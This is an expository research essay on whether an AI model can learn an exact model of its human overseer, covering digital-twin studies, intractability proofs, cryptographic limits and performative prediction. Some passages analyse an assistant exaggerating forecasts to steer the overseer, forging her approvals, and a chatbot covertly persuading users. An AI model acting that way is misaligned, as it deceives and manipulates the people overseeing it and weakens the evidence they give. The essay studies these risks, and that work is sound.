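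A "digital twin" in this research is a language model that answers on behalf of a particular person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave each twin the person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people, on topics including politics, privacy, luxury goods and hiring algorithms, and asked the twins the same questions.

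Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as one minus the average error, with the error expressed as a share of the answer scale. The twins scored 0.748, models given only demographic facts scored 0.746, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. Even random answers scored 0.629, so a respectable score is easy to get on this measure.

Peng and colleagues also checked, for each of 164 outcomes, whether the people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.20, compared with 0.145 when the twins used demographic facts alone. So the 500 answers helped to tell people apart, but only a little.

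Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how predictions can look accurate while containing little about the individual. They split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. If most people rate a product between 4 and 6 out of 7, a model that always predicts 5 will usually be within one point, though it uses no information about the individual. In all four datasets they examined, the average answer predicted individuals' answers more accurately than the language model did.

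Some of each deviation is noise. To measure how much, Ahn and colleagues used 2,057 people who had answered the same questions twice, usually about four weeks apart. They found that 61% of the variance in the deviations was stable. The language model's predictions accounted for 5% of the variance, or about a twelfth of the stable part.

These shares can be converted to bits to compare them with the earlier count. If the deviations follow a normal distribution, one answer gives about 0.68 bits of stable information about how a person differs from the average. The model's predictions supplied about 0.04 bits of that in advance. At 0.68 bits each, 500 answers from a set of surveys that took nearly two and a half hours provide at most 340 bits about the person.

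If a few hundred bits were enough to describe everything that sets one person apart, surveys like this should allow good predictions on new questions. The predictions are poor, which suggests that D is much larger. One possible reason is that, in Ahn and colleagues' results, only about a tenth of the stable variance came from a general tendency to answer higher or lower than other people. The rest was specific to the question, such as a liking for jazz in someone who dislikes cilantro.

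But the models may also be using their information badly. Given the same personal records, a simple statistical method trained on other people's answers to the same questions accounted for 15% of the variance in the deviations, nearly three times as much as the language model. Park and colleagues' better results also suggest this, though their task was easier in one respect because the model was given the person's other answers to the same survey. The experiments show that current models are far from exact on unfamiliar questions, but not how much of the gap is due to missing data.

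### Predicting a group is easier

Language models predict groups much better than individuals. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. Across 476 treatment effects, the predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85.

A model can predict a group's average accurately without predicting its members accurately, because personal deviations largely cancel out in an average. If a model's predictions were shuffled so that each went to the wrong person, the predicted average and spread for the group would stay the same, but all the information about individuals would be lost.

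Training on more behavior can improve predictions about groups while leaving predictions about individuals weak. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people. On studies not in the training data, their best model's predictions were 36% closer to the true distributions of answers. Yet when Ahn and colleagues tested a model trained on this dataset, its predictions accounted for less than 2% of the variance in individual deviations. In two other cases, extra training on human answers made language models worse at predicting what was stable and specific to each person. In one of them, the spread of the predicted answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the added variation did not match the differences between the actual people.

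*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide among 20 models. General-purpose models tended to predict too little variety in people's behavior. Models trained on behavioral data preserved the variety better but were often worse at predicting individuals.

Chiron, a model from November 2026, improves on both tasks. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained it on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments, then tested it on people who were not in the training data. Given some of a person's answers or writing, it predicted the withheld answers correctly 50.4% of the time on average across 29 areas of behavior, while general-purpose frontier models scored 39% to 42%. Its advantage was much greater for groups, where its predictions of experimental effect sizes were off by an average of 0.22 standard deviations,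 compared with 1.25 to 3.9 for the other models. For individuals, 50.4% could be near the limit of what can be predicted or far below it, depending on how consistent those people are.

### Accurate on average, wrong in a new situation

All these scores are averages, which can hide large differences between kinds of situations. In Ahn and colleagues' data, the language model predicted a fair amount of what was specific to each person on ten questions about government policy. It accounted for 13.4 of the 55.7 percentage points of variance that were stable and specific to the question. On 29 questions about other things, it accounted for 0.4 of 49.7. A learner that can predict the editor's political views may still be almost unable to predict which letters she will like.

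The problem is worse for rare situations. Suppose one letter in 10,000 offers the editor a bribe. The assistant has an exact model of how she handles all other letters, but it gives only a 1% probability to what she does with that one. This adds ln(100), or about 4.6, to its total loss. The average loss per letter rises by less than 0.0005, which is about 300 times smaller than the difference between Centaur and Llama. No test of ordinary size would reveal the error, and if no such letter ever arrives, the error adds nothing to the loss.

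The ln(1/w) bound doesn't rule out this error. A rival hypothesis could match the editor's true policy on every letter except those that offer a bribe. Letters without bribes would change the weights of both hypotheses by the same factor, so after a million of them the rival would be exactly as plausible, relative to the truth, as it was at the start. Data about other people could help if enough of them had faced bribes and the editor resembled them, but her policy also covers histories that nobody has lived through, for which there are no such data.

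Without such data, the learner has to rely on its prior. If describing an editor who is honest except when offered money takes 20 more bits than describing one who is always honest, a prior that favors short descriptions gives the first hypothesis about a millionth of the weight of the second. This helps if she is always honest, but if she makes the exception, the learner will be almost certain of the wrong answer until someone first offers her money.

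## Whether learning a human from behavior is computationally intractable

A learner may have enough data to identify its overseer but not enough computing power to do so. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, study problems where efficient algorithms need more data than would be enough with unlimited computation. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, go much further. They claim to have proved that no efficient method can learn from human data to behave even roughly like a human, however good the data are.

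A problem is tractable, or efficiently solvable, if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, uses a salad bar to illustrate a method whose steps grow faster than that. Any two ingredients might clash, so a diner looking for the best salad tries every combination of n ingredients, which makes 2^n − 1 salads. At a billion salads per second, this takes 13 days for 50 ingredients and almost 37 years for 60.

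### The Ingenia Theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as necessary from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with a behavior b that a human might show in it, and the data contain no errors. D may come from a single mind, so the engineer could be trying to model the editor. The engineer can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

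Let B be the set of all possible behaviors, B_s the behaviors that would be human-like in situation s, and n the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The engineer has to find a program A, at most K bits long, such that for a randomly drawn situation

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of blind guessing. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. The method may even fail to find such a program most of the time. If the editor can only approve or reject each letter, and only one answer is right, the program only has to be right slightly more than half the time.

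The Ingenia Theorem states that this problem is intractable. Its proof relies on a second problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, which concerns a source of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. Either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of at most k bits does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to find out which. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that this is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue as follows:

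1. Suppose some efficient method M solves Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behavior, set K equal to k, and run M on the pairs.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh pairs. Repeat this a reasonable number of times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".
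5. This procedure would solve an NP-hard problem efficiently. Hardly anybody believes that is possible, so M does not exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that today's AI systems only appear to resemble people. They write that the systems will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations" no matter how much the technology improves.

### Pairs that have nothing to do with people

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the error in the second step. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human data, but the proof runs that method on pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, which nobody has shown to resemble human behavior. If the method fails on those pairs, there is no contradiction. The proof works only if D can be any distribution an efficient program can sample from. In that case, it shows that no efficient method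 learns all of these distributions, which computer scientists already knew, as Guerzhoy notes.

He also shows that the proof would establish too much. Its reasoning is unchanged if "human behavior" is replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard test collection. Learning to label those photographs would then be intractable, though neural networks have done it well since 2012. By the same reasoning, it would be intractable to learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

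Human behavior has structure that an arbitrary distribution lacks. For example, chess players make legal moves, which rules out most conceivable ways of responding to a position. A learner with built-in biases that suit this structure may succeed where a general-purpose learner would fail. Guerzhoy compares the proof to calling one logic puzzle hard because puzzles of its type are NP-hard, even though some puzzles of that type are easy because of their special form.

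Van Rooij and colleagues argue that they gave their engineer better conditions than any real engineer has, so the real problem can only be harder. Guerzhoy replies that they made the problem easier in some ways but never showed that they hadn't made it harder in others. This seems right, since a method that has to work for every distribution must do much more than one that only has to work for people. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij also considers it important that D must be a distribution an efficient program can sample from. That restriction still allows distributions full of strings no human would produce.

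Another weakness of the proof comes from the limit K on the program's length. In Hirahara's construction, whenever a short program predicts y perfectly, the rule it follows is linear, meaning that it checks whether a certain subset of the bits in x contains an odd number of ones. Hirahara points out that a linear rule that fits the data is easy to find with Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations. The hard part is deciding whether a very short program can express the rule.

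Suppose each letter has 1,000 yes-or-no features, and the editor approves it if an odd number of the features in some secret subset are present. There are 2^1000 such rules, so by the sample bound for finite classes, about 14,000 letters are enough for an error rate of 5% with a 1% risk of an unlucky sample. An ordinary laptop can solve the resulting equations quickly, and storing the answer takes 1,000 bits. The engineer's task is hard only if K is smaller than 1,000 bits, but van Rooij and colleagues describe K as the available computer memory, and a phone has about a billion times that much. So a learner that could use a slightly larger program would easily predict even the artificial data in the proof.

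### What is left of the claim

Guerzhoy's rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper. Guerzhoy's *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) added an argument from the origin of humans. If physical processes on Earth produced people, and no efficient process can produce beings with human-level language, then, surprisingly, either the hard problems in NP have efficient solutions or an exponentially unlikely event happened there.

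That is a fair reply to somebody who thinks human-level AI is infeasible, but it does little to show that modeling the editor is feasible. Evolution only had to produce people of some kind, and it may be much harder for a learner to match one particular person who already exists.

The experiments on predicting people don't settle the matter either. The models that Park and colleagues tested on survey answers did far better than random guessing, well above the theorem's low threshold. But the theorem concerns increasingly complex situations, so van Rooij and colleagues can answer that surveys are too simple to test it. They then need another reason to expect failure in complex situations, because their theorem doesn't provide one for human data.

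Guerzhoy says he hasn't proved the opposite claim, that human behavior is tractable to learn. He also considers repairing the proof by arguing that people can carry out algorithms, so some of their behavior may be as hard to learn as the output of an arbitrary program. He objects that human working memory is small, so a person would often need pen and paper. If the data include what is on the paper, learning may become easy. Otherwise, the problem may become unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret pad of random digits.

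Even an unnatural problem, though, is enough to make an exact model intractable to learn. Someone building a human-like AI can ignore the secret pad, since hardly anything people do depends on one. But an exact model of the editor must also predict her behavior correctly in the histories where she sits down with a pencil and a secret.

### An editor with a secret key

Suppose the editor writes a code on every letter she approves, so the printer can check the approval is genuine. She works out the code with pencil and paper from the letter's number and a secret key. The assistant sees the numbers and the codes, but not the key or her calculations.

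In *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986), Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali explained how to make such codes unpredictable. Their method uses a pseudorandom generator, a fast procedure that turns a short random string into one twice as long that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random string. The editor writes the letter's number in binary and applies the generator to her key. She keeps the left half of the result if the first digit is 0 and the right half if it is 1. She then applies the generator to that half, uses the next digit to choose again, and continues through the last digit. The final string she keeps is the code. With 40 binary digits, she can number a trillion letters and label each by running the generator 40 times.

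The result is a pseudorandom function. Her key determines every code, but no efficient observer without the key can tell her codes from codes chosen by coin flips, even if the observer can pick the letter numbers.

It follows that no efficient learner can predict the codes. Suppose one could study some codes and then guess the first bit of a new one with 60% accuracy. Anyone could then use it to test whether a set of codes came from the editor or from coin flips. Its guesses would be right 60% of the time for the editor's codes and half the time for coin flips, and a few hundred guesses would be enough to tell the two apart. Since no efficient test can do this, no efficient learner can do more than negligibly better than chance.

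In practice, she could use a standard cipher such as AES with a 128-bit key. Encrypting one number takes a little over a thousand table lookups and additions on small blocks of bits, so a patient person could do it by hand in an afternoon. None of the obstacles in the earlier sections would keep an exact model of this part of her policy out of the learner's hypothesis class:

- The model has a short description, consisting of the program for the cipher and 128 bits for the key.
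- It takes almost no computation to run, so irreflexivity doesn't exclude it.
- A handful of codes contains enough information to single out the key.
- If the assistant gives every key the same prior weight, the true one has a weight of 2^(−128), and the halving argument limits the assistant to 128 mistakes in predicting the bits of her codes.

But the assistant has to find the keys that fit the codes among about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. A machine that tested 10^20 keys per second would need about 100 billion years to try them all. The cipher is useful only because nobody knows a shortcut that makes this search feasible. This reverses the situation with the two clique functions, which were easy to tell apart but took too much computation to run.

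The cipher supports the fourth step of the original argument better than counting all the people an overseer might have been does, because a neural network can have an astronomical number of possible settings and still be easy to train. The cipher is hard to learn because there is no known way to approach the right key gradually, since a key with one wrong bit produces codes that look unrelated to the true ones.

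In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), Kearns and Valiant extended this kind of result to much simpler rules: logical formulas, machines with a limited number of internal states, and shallow networks of units that switch on above a threshold. If certain problems in cryptography are hard, such as factoring large numbers of a particular form, then for any efficient learner, each of these classes contains a rule on which it can't do noticeably better than guessing. The learner may express its predictions in any form that is efficient to run, and its program has no fixed length limit, so these results avoid the weakness that K creates in the Ingenia Theorem.

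All of this depends on unproved assumptions. Hirahara reports that if the problems in NP were easy on average, learning would be feasible for a wide range of data sources, and cryptography of this kind would fail. Hirahara and Nanashima, in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, tie the existence of one-way functions, the basic ingredient of such cryptography, to how hard it is to estimate the length of the shortest program that does well in agnostic learning. Computer scientists would prefer to show that learning is NP-hard (as hard as the hardest problems in NP) without a tight limit on the program's length, but Hirahara describes formal barriers to this. Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026), in *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*, obtain hardness results of this type, but only under assumptions about cryptography and the length of logical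 proofs.

### Passwords computed in the head

The editor could run the password scheme from *Towards Human Computable Passwords* (Blocki, Blum, Datta and Vempala, 2017) in her head, which avoids the objection that an editor who runs a cipher by hand is really operating a slow computer made of paper. She memorizes a random digit for each of n pictures. To log in, she looks at 14 of the pictures on a screen and responds with a single digit, and she repeats this with new pictures until the password is long enough. The screen doesn't have to be private, because only the digits she memorized are secret.

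The pictures on the screen are numbered from 0 to 13. She adds the digits for pictures 10 and 11, and the last digit of the sum is the number of the picture she uses next, from 0 to 9. She then adds that picture's digit to the digits for pictures 12 and 13, and the last digit of this sum is her answer. Suppose pictures 10 and 11 stand for 3 and 9. Their sum is 12, so she uses picture 2. If that picture stands for 7, and the last two stand for 5 and 4, the sum is 16 and she answers 6. Blocki and colleagues count nine simple operations in this calculation, such as recalling a digit or adding two digits.

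If she has memorized 100 pictures, her secret has 100 digits. Each answer is one digit, so an observer needs at least about 100 answers to recover the whole secret. Blocki and colleagues prove that a "statistical" learner, which uses only averages over many answers, needs on the order of n^1.5 answers for a secret of n digits, or about 1,000 for 100 digits, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They also prove that forging her passwords is essentially as hard as recovering the secret.

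The exponent is half the smallest number of secret digits that, taken together, correlate with her answer. No one or two digits do, so a statistical learner must use at least three together, namely the last two and one of the first ten. In a variant that uses one picture to make the selection and adds three at the end, the learner must use four. The exponent is then 2, so the learner needs about 10,000 answers for 100 pictures, though each answer still takes her nine operations.

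Gaussian elimination, which is not a statistical method in this sense, can break the scheme at this size. Suppose the assistant has seen 20,000 answers from the first version. It picks ten of the 100 pictures and guesses their digits, with ten billion possible guesses. In about 180 of the challenges, both of the selecting pictures will be among those ten. For each of these, the guess determines which picture she used, so her answer becomes a simple equation in the unknown digits. The assistant solves the equations and discards the guess if they contradict each other. Each guess takes one or two million operations. Carlsmith considers 10^15 operations per second probably enough to match a brain, and a machine that fast could try every guess in about 15 seconds.

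By then the editor would have entered 2,000 ten-digit passwords, so the scheme could serve her well for years. But it is weaker evidence about the limits of modeling people than the pencil-and-paper case. It shows that a person can, with little effort, make many learners need more data than would be enough in principle, but not that a person working in their head can forever prevent a determined learner from learning their behavior.

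### The best forecast without the key

The cryptographic results are about the worst case over people. They apply to nearly every key an editor might choose, but only if she has a key and uses it. An editor who doesn't may be easy to learn, or hard to learn for other reasons, and the theorems don't settle which. They also don't rule out an efficient learner for any one editor. A program with her key built in would predict her codes perfectly, but the designer can't write that program without already knowing the key.

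Even an editor without a key has a policy that covers histories in which somebody gives her one. If the assistant sees her receive the key, it can use it to predict the codes as well as she can write them. If she receives it in private, the assistant is in the same position as before. If she makes up a key herself, the assistant's uncertainty about her codes comes from whatever went on in her head when she chose it.

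The assistant can still make a very good forecast of the codes by giving each bit an even chance of being zero or one. This forecast has a log loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, per bit, while the exact model has a loss of zero. But no efficient learner without the key can do noticeably better, and the assistant can make this forecast without data or training.

An auditor without the key also could not show that the forecast is wrong. The auditor might look for a recognizable group of letters in which the first bit of the code is usually one, such as letters with even numbers or letters that follow a code ending in zero. If an efficient search could find such a group and the pattern held up on new letters, the search would provide a test that distinguishes the editor's codes from coin flips. The cryptographic assumption rules out such a test. An auditor with the key could refute the forecast with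 a single letter by writing down its whole code in advance.

For many purposes, the assistant loses nothing by learning only which letters the editor approves and leaving the codes to her. She would presumably prefer this, since an assistant that could predict the codes could also forge her approvals.

It is hard for the assistant to know when to settle for treating the editor's choices as random. If it treated all of them that way, it would learn nothing about her taste in letters. A habit that looks random may depend on chance or a hidden computation, or it may follow a pattern that a better learner would find. The assistant doesn't need to distinguish chance from a computation it can't feasibly reproduce, because its forecast should be the same in both cases. But it does need to keep looking for a pattern, and no efficient general method can show that there is none.

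## What changes when the human reads the AI's output

So far, the editor hasn't seen the assistant's predictions about her. Suppose the assistant now prints one at the top of every letter, either "you will approve this" or "you will reject this". The editor resents being predicted and always does the opposite, so every printed prediction is wrong. A larger assistant would do no better, because her reaction depends only on the words she reads, not on how much computation went into choosing them. Kosoy mentioned this problem on AXRP as one reason an agent can't have a perfect model of itself.

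Legg defeated predictors with sequences generated by programs that have to run the predictor themselves. The editor doesn't have to run it, because the assistant does the computing and gives her the result. A person with a very simple rule can therefore defeat a predictor of any size.

But an exact model of this editor is easy to write, because the printed prediction is part of the history that her policy responds to. She rejects if told she will approve and approves if told she will reject, which takes one line of code. The assistant could be certain of this policy and still have no true prediction to print. Her case therefore shows that some true models can't be turned into true announcements, but it doesn't show that the learner's hypothesis class excludes her.

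### Predictions that nobody announces

In the 1960s, philosophers argued about whether a contrary person could also defeat a prediction that nobody told her. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, thought she could, and pointed out that people often find out about predictions without being told. When an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver, for example, the driver can tell that the agent expects another accident, and may take more care as a result.

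Scriven imagines a person who cares more about surprising the predictor than about which option she gets. She knows what information the predictor has and can work out everything it implies before she chooses. If it implies that she will approve a letter, she works this out, just as the predictor did, and rejects the letter, which makes the prediction false. The same reasoning applies to every other option, so the information must imply either a false prediction or none. Scriven concluded that keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because the predictor can't derive a correct one in the first place.

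Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), found a hidden premise in this argument. Scriven took for granted that the predictor and the person can both have enough computation at the same time. The predictor needs enough to work out what the person will do, including whatever she computes about the predictor, and she needs enough to repeat the predictor's calculation, including whatever it computes about her. Lewis and Richardson call Scriven's assumption the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it.

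Suppose, for example, that repeating a calculation always takes at least one more step than the original. If the predictor uses a million steps, the editor needs at least 1,000,001 to repeat them, and the predictor would then need at least 1,000,002 to predict the editor, so they can't both finish. A large enough predictor can predict any given editor, and an editor with enough computing power can escape any given predictor, but it doesn't follow that both can succeed against each other.

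Letting the editor compute for as long as she likes doesn't help, because the predictor can then have unlimited time too. Either both eventually finish, and the premise holds again, or neither ever stops, and Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

This reply seems right, and it favors a learner that is larger than the human. A silent assistant with 100,000 times the editor's computing power could finish its prediction, and she could not repeat the calculation. She could still leave her choice to a random device, as Scriven also suggests. That would limit how often the assistant guesses correctly, but an exact model would still be possible. If she tosses a fair coin, the exact model gives each verdict a probability of 1/2.

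The reply does not help with printed predictions. Lewis and Richardson accept that a contrary person who hears the prediction will choose something else. Their objection is about the computation needed to work out the prediction, which she doesn't have to do if the prediction is announced. The assistant can't avoid this by anticipating her defiance and reversing its prediction before printing it, because she responds to whatever it prints.

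### Announcements that come true

The assistant has more predictions to choose from if it can announce a probability instead of a yes or no. Scriven thought that a contrary person could defeat these predictions too. If the predictor concludes that she will choose from a certain half of her options r% of the time, she can choose from it (100 − r)% of the time instead. But if r is 50, following this rule makes the prediction true.

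Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, found a general version of this exception in 1954. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain their result in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which may, and asked when a public prediction can still come true.

Let R(p) be the probability that the editor approves a letter after she hears that her probability of approving it is p. The announcement is true if

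R(p) = p

A value of p that satisfies this equation is called a fixed point. It is a prediction that stays true after the person has heard it. At least one exists if R is continuous, meaning that her response never jumps as the announcement changes. The graph of R is a curve in a square whose diagonal marks where the response equals the announcement. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at p = 0 and ends on or below it at p = 1. Because the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

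Suppose that R(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. If the assistant announces 0.9, the editor approves with probability 0.18. If it announces 0.2, she approves with probability 0.74. But if it announces 0.5, she approves with probability exactly 0.5. So the assistant can give her an accurate forecast even though a higher forecast always makes her less likely to approve.

If her chance of approving jumps at some announced probability, there may be no accurate announcement. Suppose she approves 90% of the time when the announced probability is below 0.5, and 10% of the time otherwise. Then every announcement below 0.5 is too low, and all the others are too high. The same problem arises with the editor who reads only "approve" or "reject", because the assistant can't announce anything in between.

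### Retraining on the human's reactions

The assistant may know that a fixed point exists without knowing where it is. To find it, the assistant could announce a probability, see how often the editor approves, update its prediction and try again. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied when this kind of repeated retraining works. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

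"Performative Prediction" measures a model by its performative risk, which is its average error on the data that result from using it. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on those data. Retraining a stable model on the data it produces leaves it unchanged.

For the editor with R(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, an assistant that first announces 0.9 next announces 0.18, then about 0.76, 0.30 and 0.66. Each announcement is 20% closer to the fixed point, 0.5, than the one before. After 17 rounds of retraining, the announcement is within 0.01 of the fixed point, if the assistant sees enough letters in each round to measure the editor's approval rate accurately.

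The general condition for convergence is

ε < γ/β

ε measures how much the data change when the model changes. γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss, the formula that scores the model's errors, curves as the model changes. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the model change. If the condition holds, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. In the editor's case, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.8.

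If she reacts more strongly, retraining can fail even though a true announcement exists. Suppose R(p) = 1.1 − 1.2p, cut off at 0 and 1. The fixed point is still 0.5, but an assistant that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.38, then to 0.64, and eventually alternates between 0 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler example in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. This example has no stable model, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

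The assistant may have a reason to announce a false forecast even when it could announce a true one. In another of their examples, the outcome moves toward the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that when the assistant announces a probability p, the editor approves short letters with probability 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.5). The forecast matches her approval rate only at the fixed point, 0.75, where the average squared error is 0.1875. If the assistant announces 0.83 instead, she approves about 77% of the time, so the forecast is false. But the average squared error falls to about 0.183, because the exaggeration makes her more predictable. An assistant trained to minimize its performative risk would therefore learn to exaggerate.

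Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which improves predictions about people as they are, from steering, which changes people's behavior so that it is easier to predict. Steering is a particular danger in value learning. If the editor approves letters because the assistant said she would, her approval is weaker evidence of what she wants.

Steering matters less if she barely reacts. If the 0.2 in her formula were 0.02, the true announcement would be 0.704 and the one with the lowest error would be 0.708. With stronger reactions, a stable model can be very inaccurate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can converge to a model with the highest possible performative risk.

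Newer work doesn't require responses to be continuous. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a learner can always find calibrated predictions efficiently if it may randomize them. Predictions are calibrated here if they pass a list of tests chosen in advance. Each test weights the errors differently, for instance by counting only short letters, and the weighted errors must average nearly zero. For 100 tests and the 500,000 letters of the editor's career, one of his bounds keeps every test's average weighted error to about 0.03 or less, with 99% confidence.

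The editor whose response jumps at 0.5 shows how this is possible. Suppose the assistant randomly announces 0.49 for half of the letters and 0.51 for the other half. She approves 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Overall, she approves half of the letters, which matches the average announcement of 0.5. A test that treats 0.49 and 0.51 almost alike will therefore find almost no error, but an auditor who separates the two groups will find that the announcements in each are off by 41 percentage points. The bound avoids this problem by assuming that each test varies continuously with the announced probability.

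Perdomo also proves that a forecast can pass such tests and still be useless. For example, an editor might be so suggestible that she approves each letter with whatever probability the assistant announces. An announcement of 0.5 is then perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help predict which letters she will approve, and it has the highest average squared error of any announcement. An announcement of 1 is also perfectly calibrated, and it is always right. The assistant can choose either forecast, but neither gives any information about her taste in letters.

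The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that it is sometimes more practical to model people's reactions directly, such as how drivers respond to a traffic prediction. In the editor's case, the assistant would learn R itself, which is part of her policy. It could then look for a fixed point without testing each announcement on her, but it would again need a hypothesis class that contains the right R or something close to it.

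### Where the AI's own complexity enters

An exact model of the editor reacting to a single letter doesn't have to include the AI that wrote it. She would respond the same way if a much simpler program had produced the same words and she believed the same things about their source. The model needs the text as an input, but it doesn't need to reproduce the computation that generated it.

The overseer's beliefs about the source can matter a great deal, though. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed British policies with a persuasive chatbot. Some participants first saw a card disclosing the chatbot's intent and exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 issues, by an estimated 2 points or more on each.

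In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its influence. So a model of the editor has to include what she has learned about the assistant and predict when that knowledge will change her response. Her knowledge and its effect on her are still facts about her and what she has read.

When the assistant plans over many exchanges, it has to predict its own behavior as well as the editor's. To predict what she will do with the hundredth letter from now, it has to predict what she will have read by then, including its own future drafts. Those drafts depend on her verdicts along the way and on what the assistant will have learned from them. An exact model of the editor and the assistant together would take more computation than the assistant has, so irreflexivity rules it out, even if the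 assistant could run an exact model of the editor alone.

A model of the editor alone could still give the right probability for her next action after any particular exchange. The difficulty is the number of possible exchanges. If the assistant can send either of two drafts and she can approve or reject it, each letter has four possible results, so 20 letters have 4^20, or about a trillion, possible histories. To work out which are likely, the assistant has to know what it would do at every step, including how it would revise its opinion of her.

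The assistant can make its own outputs easier to predict by committing to a simple rule. If it promises to send the safe draft for the next 100 letters, those outputs are trivial to predict, and the combined system takes hardly more computation than the editor alone. But the assistant then can't use anything it learns from her in the meantime. A slightly more flexible rule might be to send a bold draft only after she has approved five safe ones in a row. The assistant can predict itself under any rule that takes much less computation than its full reasoning, but it has to give up some of that reasoning to follow the rule.

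The editor also predicts how the assistant will respond to her. She may approve a mediocre draft because she expects the assistant to learn from a mild correction, or reject a good one to discourage a habit. An exact model of her has to include the expectations behind these decisions, but it does not have to include an exact model of the assistant, because her expectations may be rough or wrong.

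More general results also limit what two systems in the same world can know about each other. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarizes David Wolpert's work on devices that observe, predict and control things while being part of the universe. Wolpert found limits on how far two such devices can control each other. The editor and the assistant have this kind of relationship, because she corrects its work and it influences hers. But limits on mutual control do not by themselves prevent a large learner from predicting a smaller human to whom it gives no information.

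### Why the assistant can't always stay silent

The assistant could put its prediction in a sealed file that the editor opens only after making her choice, so that she can't deliberately defy it. The assistant could even record a complete table of how she would respond to every possible announcement, and every entry could be correct, however contrary she is. But if she reads the table before choosing, she can defy whichever entry applies to her. Reading it puts her in a new situation that the table did not describe.

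Sealed predictions are a good way to test a model, but an assistant usually makes predictions in order to act on them. If it sends the editor only one draft, she can guess that it expects her approval, much as Scriven's driver can guess what the insurance agent expects. Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator asks the human to act when its models disagree, so its requests reveal when it is uncertain about her. The choice between two drafts can reveal at most one bit about the prediction, but the assistant can avoid revealing anything only by ignoring the prediction when it chooses.

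Oversight also requires the assistant to disclose predictions about the editor. If she asks whether she will regret sending a letter, an honest answer is a prediction about her, and hearing it may change what she does. If the assistant expects her to overlook a mistake on the third page, keeping this prediction secret makes it more likely to come true but leaves her worse off. A good assistant should warn her, even though the warning makes its forecast wrong.

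The assistant can often avoid a false announcement without hiding anything important. It can point out the mistake without forecasting whether she will fix it, or tell her how she has reacted to similar letters in the past. It can also announce a fixed point if it knows one. If her response jumps and she insists on a forecast, it can say that no single number it gives her would come true. These options all depend on how she will react to them, so the assistant still has to model her as a reader.

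### How much AI conversations change people

If people hardly responded to what an AI told them, a model that ignored their reactions would be almost right. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured two very different kinds of influence. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

- One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up.
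- Another used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points on the same question.

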